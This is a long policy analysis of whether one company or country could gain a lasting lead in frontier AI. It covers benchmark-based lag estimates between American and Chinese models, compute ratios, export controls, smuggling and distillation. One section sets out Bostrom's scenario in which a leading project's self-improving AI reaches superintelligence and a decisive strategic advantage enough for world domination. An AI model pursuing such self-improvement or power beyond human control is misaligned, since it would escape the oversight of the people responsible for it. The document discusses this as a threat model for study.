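# Could a single actor gain a multi-year lead in frontier AI, and what would follow?

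## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. An actor may be a company, a country or a bloc of countries. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and any actor trying to catch up is a follower. Leads have so far been short. Chinese models, for example, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Researchers disagree about whether one actor could get a year or more ahead of everyone else and stay there, and about what that actor could then do.

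### How a frontier model comes about

Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing and computer code. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the values to make the next round slightly better. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, until it can follow instructions, use software tools and work through long problems.

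A model's weights are the values set by training. Anyone who has them can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

Developing, training and running AI models takes computing power (compute), which requires specialised chips and the money to pay for them. A developer also needs data, algorithms (the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model) and staff who can make those methods work at scale.

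*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives rough rates for two of these inputs. The compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, was therefore rising more than tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text. GPT-4, released about four years later, could answer sophisticated questions about science and law, and took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute.

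Effective compute measures chips and ideas on a single scale. A follower with the leader's algorithms but a third of its chips has a third of the leader's effective compute, and so does a follower with as many chips as the leader but algorithms a year out of date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, both are a little under six months behind. Their prospects differ, however, because ideas are easier to copy than chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noting that anyone can use a published algorithm at little cost and that researchers carry ideas with them when they change employers. If every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences would come mainly from compute and data.

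### Calendar lead and capability gap

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them at a given moment.

Measuring the gap requires a common scale. A widely used one is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scores roughly 8 points higher than GPT-5 on the index.

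On a hypothetical graph of index scores over time, the leader's best score rises in a straight line, and the follower's line runs parallel to it, six months to the right. The horizontal distance between the lines is the calendar lead, and the vertical distance is the capability gap. While both actors improve at the same steady rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag. If both lines become steeper but stay six months apart, the capability gap grows while the calendar lead stays the same.

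Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that training improved by only 6 points a year. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower could stay six months behind the leader year after year while the gap in capability grows.

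The calendar lead, the time a follower will take to reach the leader's present level, can't be observed until the follower gets there. Analysts can instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two figures agree only if the follower now moves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader has been gaining 14 points a year and is 7 points ahead, so it was at the follower's level six months ago. At 14 points a year, the follower would reach the leader's present level in six months. At 6 points a year it would need fourteen months, making the calendar lead more than twice the lag measured from past data. By then the leader, at its old pace, would have gained another 16 points.

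Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, took the same arithmetic much further. If AI makes the world change 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would correspond to a lead of 30 to 300 years in that era. Kokotajlo thought that even 30 years had at times been enough for one great power to defeat the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, and gave the example of navies, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo presented this only as an argument by analogy. The argument also depends on treating a difference in ability as a difference in power, which the index cannot support because ECI points measure performance on tests, not what that performance is worth in a war or a market.

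### Who can lead, and in what

In the simplest case, the leader is a single company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held the top ECI score at some point since September 2024. A government could also run a national project like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. A country can lead without such a project if the best companies happen to work there. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese firms. An alliance could lead by pooling its members' chips, money and markets.

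A country can lead in frontier AI for years while competition among its companies keeps each company's lead short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it 23 days later, on 11 December. The United States kept its lead throughout, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A country's lead does not give its government control of the models, however. The companies control them unless the government takes steps to direct them.

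The kind of actor that gets ahead may depend on which input is scarcest. Bostrom argued in the 2017 paper that a single company or small group is more likely to stumble on a critical algorithm than to gain control of most of the world's computing power. Computing power tends to go to those who are already wealthy, and governments can control it to some extent. A surprise winner is therefore more likely if the scarce input is secret ideas, while a shortage of chips favours those who are already rich and powerful.

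Advanced chip production is also spread across several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes chips for American designers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that no country could produce semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States and its allies can still keep other countries from getting advanced chips, or the machines that make them, through export controls, which are government limits on sales abroad. A lead in chips does not automatically bring an equal lead in models. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that China was catching up rapidly even though such restrictions had blocked it from the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

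Leading in the use of AI across the economy is a separate matter, because it depends on workers, factories and customers. A country could hold a long lead in models while much of the new industry grows up elsewhere. In one of Forethought's examples, AI systems built in the United States instruct workers in Germany on how to make robots with existing German machinery. If only one American company could supply the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed for the business, most of the gains might go to the German manufacturers.

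### Where the question comes from

The best-known version of this question comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether one project might build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, so long before the others that it could dictate the future. Such a project would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

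Bostrom argued that the answer depends on how the usual lag between rival projects compares with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. To estimate the lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second power followed about 49 months later with the fission bomb, 36 months later with the fusion bomb and 60 months later with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. It followed within four months with satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. So leads of several years have occurred in technologies that both sides badly wanted. But Bostrom allowed that large software projects might be a closer comparison than weapons and rockets, though their typical lags are hard to establish.

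If the transition to superintelligence takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. For anything in between, either could happen, and Bostrom pointed out that the leader can end up overwhelmingly ahead even if the projects overlap. Suppose the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months before the follower. After nine months, the leader's AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and progress then becomes so fast that the AI reaches superintelligence in three more months. The leader finishes in month twelve, while the follower doesn't reach the nine-month point until month fifteen. The lag is still six months, but it now matters far more because progress has accelerated. One form of this acceleration is now called a software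 intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips.

Others expected leads to fade. In Kokotajlo's summary of their view, which he then argued against, sudden jumps in technology are rare and no project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI would spread as industrial machinery did, through trade and theft, and rivals would be close behind and ready to join forces against the front-runner. The spread of a technology from its first developer to others, by any route, is called diffusion. One route specific to AI is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one and requires no access to the leader's weights.

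The economist Robin Hanson argued that a single project is unlikely to match the capacity of the whole world quickly, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a middle position in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

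The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bostrom also counted imitation as a force working against any leader, though one that might weaken if a follower fell too far behind to understand the leader's advances. Whether a lead lasts depends largely on whether knowledge leaks out faster than the leader adds to it. Kokotajlo noted that England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but argued that a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

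Two questions remain open: whether a calendar lead of a year or more could arise and last while rivals copy, spend and spy to close it, and what such a lead would change. A leader might pull away economically until the follower could no longer restore the balance. RAND, an American research institute, calls this a decisive economic advantage, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* attributes it to compounding feedback loops. The leader might also seek military superiority, or use the extra time to make its systems safe. A lead alone guarantees none of these outcomes. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not use that position to take over the world.

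## How large are the leads today?

Judging by their released models, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, though a few put them only weeks behind. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

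### From index scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The ECI treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the questions. The blogger scaling01 describes the procedure in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results, so a model can get a score without taking every benchmark.

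To turn these scores into a lag, Epoch AI lists the models that were their country's best when released. It drops the first model on each list because its data begin in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier. For each day after that, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag for that day is the time since that date. The seven months given earlier is the average over all days.

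In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American models had been more than one point ahead of that score since 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so the lag was eight months. It then grew by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appeared and it dropped suddenly. Because of this pattern, the lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

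Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models had lagged by three months on average, or about 7 points. In its update for 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months, or 8 points.

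The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The 8-point capability gap also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier usually advances 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

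### Why other measurements disagree

Some widely quoted figures for the American lead are percentages. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put it at 2.7%. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

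Converting a percentage gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, a model 8 points behind a leader at 158 is 5% behind. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same model would be 14% behind.

The measured size of a lead also depends on the choice of tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months. In the benchmark results it published, the model was about level with American models that were two months old.

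The difference showed up mainly on tests the developer could not have seen. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private software engineering test built by CAISI, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 63%. CAISI is part of the government of the United States, one of the two rivals, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to rule out a faulty set-up.

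*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks. The team set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. From about 110 such measurements, the team estimated that open-weight models currently lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

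The team attributes this to developers of open-weight models training on some of the public test questions or tuning their models to do well on them. It suspects that the lag on real work is even longer, but calls this speculation. But some errors could make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep private questions secret, and a poor set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Even so, CAISI and the WeirdML team reached similar figures by different methods, so eight months is a better estimate of the general lag in spring 2026 than four.

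The lag also varies by field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. The institute warned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jump that two American models made in April 2026.

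### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

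Kimi K3's performance in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) supported this view. It took first place in a ranking in which people judge the results, scoring 1,679 while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

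Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, on 19. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. None tested hacking or seriously tested mathematics.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed even between broad indexes. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that company's index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, whereas a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong, and does not adjust for benchmark difficulty, so the ECI estimate is the better guide to general ability.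 It is still imprecise. The score's 90% range is 153.9 to 158.2, and these limits correspond to lags of about seven and three months respectively, based on the release dates of American models with similar scores.

In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind and thought it was at least four. He also noted that its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models. On that evidence, Kimi K3 continued China's pace of improvement but did not speed it up.

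Government testers found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven attempts in ten. In a second test, on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. These results were preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was based only on the second test.

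Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, interpreted the government tests as showing that China lagged by about six months in hacking. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he put the overall lag at six to eight months. The estimates from November 2026 are no lower. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated that the American companies led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

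### Leads between American companies

Leads between the top American companies are much shorter. First place on the index changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026, based on the scores in Epoch AI's 2026 update.

| Date of taking first place | Company | Model | ECI score | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 days |
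| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 70 days |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 days |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 96 days |

The last two columns only loosely describe a company's whole turn in first place, because OpenAI released stronger models during both of its turns. Its second turn ended in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 160, less than a point above OpenAI's best model. OpenAI later regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. On 9 November Anthropic set a record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. By then, first place had changed hands seven times in a year.

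Many of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro scored less than a point apart, but the plausible range for each score was more than 10 points wide. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, so OpenAI would not have taken the lead in December. For much of the year, the data are not precise enough to show which American company was ahead.

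### Models that are missing from the rankings

All these comparisons use the date each model became public. A company may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, or may never release it. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws in software. Epoch did not give the model a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but scaling01 estimated a score of 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in April, two months before the public rankings showed it. Some Anthropic employees had been able to use a version of the model since 24 February.

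In the same estimate, a lead can look much longer when counted forward from the leader's model. Scaling01 found a lag of about five months by counting back from Kimi K3. To count forward, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and projected that it would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. The central estimate would be just over a year if measured from the date when Anthropic's staff first had the model. This forecast fell to just under nine months when scaling01 used the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

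OpenAI has also published work by a model it had not released. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The papers are evidence of great mathematical ability, but outsiders cannot convert them into an ECI score or a lead in months. The model's results in other fields are unknown, as are the abilities of its rivals' private models at the time.

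There may be other cases like these. Axios reported in November 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees doubted these models could be released safely. If the companies hold back their best models for longer, public rankings will show a shrinking lead even when the real lead is growing.

### The longest leads so far

The longest lead in the ECI data began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No other company matched it for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.8 to GPT-4's 126. The first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

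The frontier moved slowly in that period. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only 2 or 3 points more than the original GPT-4, so Chinese developers were close to the best American models once they passed GPT-4. Even a one-year lag would now mean a gap of about 20 points, because the top public score rose by that much between November 2025 and November 2026.

Later American leads over China were shorter. By Epoch AI's 2026 scores, Chinese developers took about nine months to beat o3 and eight and a half months to beat GPT-5, both times with a Moonshot model.

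The latest jump in scores may lengthen the lead. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 174, 14 points more than Fable 5 had five months earlier. The frontier used to take a year to gain that much. Moonshot had been improving by 13.8 points a year, according to scaling01. At that pace after Kimi K3, its best model would have scored about 160 in November, the same as Fable 5 in June. Measured by how long ago the frontier reached the same score, Moonshot's lag would still be five months, but it would need another year to reach 174. Chinese developers could well speed up, as American ones just have, so this calculation shows only that a lead of a year is now plausible.

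No calendar lead in these data has reached two years. Only the American lead over China with GPT-4 exceeded one year, and no company has been a full year ahead of all its rivals.

That record covers less than four years, and followers could learn from the leader throughout. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that part of what Chinese models can do comes from the United States, through routes such as smuggled chips and distillation. We therefore cannot tell from the measured lag how far behind China would be without that help, or how quickly it would catch up if American companies slowed down.

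## Can more computing power be turned into a lasting lead?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. At recent rates of progress, that advantage gives it a lead of roughly six to nine months, which is close to most measurements of China's lag. Tighter export controls could lengthen the lead, but extending it to one to two years would probably also require American companies to keep their methods from spreading. Differences in compute between the leading American companies give leads of only weeks or a few months.

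### How compute produces a lead

The most direct use of extra compute is to train a bigger model on more data. Developers of frontier language models have increased the compute in their training runs about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. They did this by using more and better chips and training for longer.

Developers also use compute for experiments. They test new methods many times, mostly at small scale, before committing to a full training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and so should find better algorithms sooner.

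OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, whose payments help to buy the next round of chips. Revenue can turn into compute quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its quarterly spending on compute was reportedly set to double from about $3 billion to $6 billion by the second. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

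But more compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Meta's AI laboratory had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Meta never ranked first on the ECI in the year to November 2026.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

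Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. This ratio of about seven to one matches the one Dan Wang gave in Freedom Frequency in November 2026.

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate implies that China had about two million in total, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone used.

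Chinese companies can use more compute than these figures include, because they also rent chips in other countries. When a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, the chips count towards Malaysia's total.

The five American developers with the most compute are much closer together:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
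| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These estimates come from Epoch AI, which inferred most of them from electricity capacity and spending. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and other AI.

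### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has g^t times as much as it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Solving for t, with ln standing for the natural logarithm, gives:

lag in years = ln R / ln g

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a growth rate for compute of 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 18 months behind. If better algorithms also triple what both sides get out of each chip every year, the follower's effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, and the lag falls to about 11 months.

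Epoch AI's latest figures imply an even shorter lead. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that better software, including better training data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year. A tenfold compute deficit would then mean a lag of only seven months, and China's actual deficit, about sevenfold, would mean a lag of six.

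The software figure is very uncertain. Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold a year, which would put a follower with a sevenfold deficit from ten to four months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about threefold or fourfold. Ho's guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, which most published estimates do not fully capture. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least compute any developer had needed to reach a given score fell about 60-fold a year. This measure suits a follower well, because a follower only has to match what someone else has already done.

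The table below applies the formula to four compute ratios, assuming that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's software does not improve | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 11-fold | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 25-fold | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
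| 50-fold | 29 months | 17 months | 12 months |

A sevenfold compute deficit fits the measured lag of four to nine months if software improves threefold to tenfold a year. The fit could be partly luck, because a national total is a poor guide to what any one developer can use. A Chinese company with a tenth of its country's compute, for example, would have had about a ninth as much as OpenAI. But distillation and rented foreign chips let Chinese companies do better than the national total would suggest.

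The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so even large changes in compute have modest effects. Each doubling of the American advantage adds two months if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or five months if it grows only fivefold. At a constant rate of progress, a steady seven-to-one advantage keeps the follower the same number of months behind, so the leader has to keep raising the ratio to lengthen the lead.

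The formula assumes that a new method helps everyone equally, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If the same pattern holds at the frontier, a follower with few chips benefits less from the same published idea. In the extreme case, where software gains come only from training at larger scale, a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power would lag by about 15 months. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 calculations, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

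### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. They would have to close two routes by which Chinese developers keep up: access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and distillation of American models.

The paper's argument about chips relies largely on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Anthropic cited an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study estimating that, if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

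Later work supports the figures for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

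By then its weaker processors will also hold it back. Without the most advanced chipmaking machines, Huawei's manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's does. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

A difference in chip production soon becomes a difference in total compute because the stock of chips is growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Suppose the United States starts with a sevenfold advantage in total compute and then adds 25 times as much each year as China, which is roughly the present ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. Its advantage would grow to about 12-fold after one year and 18-fold after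 two. An elevenfold advantage is therefore plausible if controls work well.

Such an advantage would probably not produce Anthropic's lead by itself. As the table shows, it is worth seven months if Chinese software improves tenfold a year and 11 months if it improves threefold. To reach a lead of 12 to 24 months, American companies would also have to stop their software advances from spreading. Suppose software improves tenfold a year, and China has an eleventh of the compute and software that is a year behind. It would then have 110 times less effective compute and lag by about 14 months.

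Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, also attributes much of China's progress to distillation. He said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers whose models are cheaper, and in its paper it asks the government to restrict their access to chips, deter them from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. It also argues that a close race would weaken safety work. Epoch reached similar hardware figures, so readers need not rely on Anthropic alone for those. But Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the range of 12 to 24 months, which has no comparable support.

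### Smuggling, rented chips and the November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, which McGuire described in *China's AI Chip Deficit* as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there. Sales then stalled while companies waited for regulators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

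Decisions about chip exports can greatly change the compute ratio. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and smuggling stopped. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a more powerful chip than the H200, it would gain less than four times as much. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, a lasting 31-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about ten months, and a lasting fourfold advantage would amount to about four months.

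Enforcement has been weak. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

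Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asian data centres, as Anthropic noted, citing the Financial Times.

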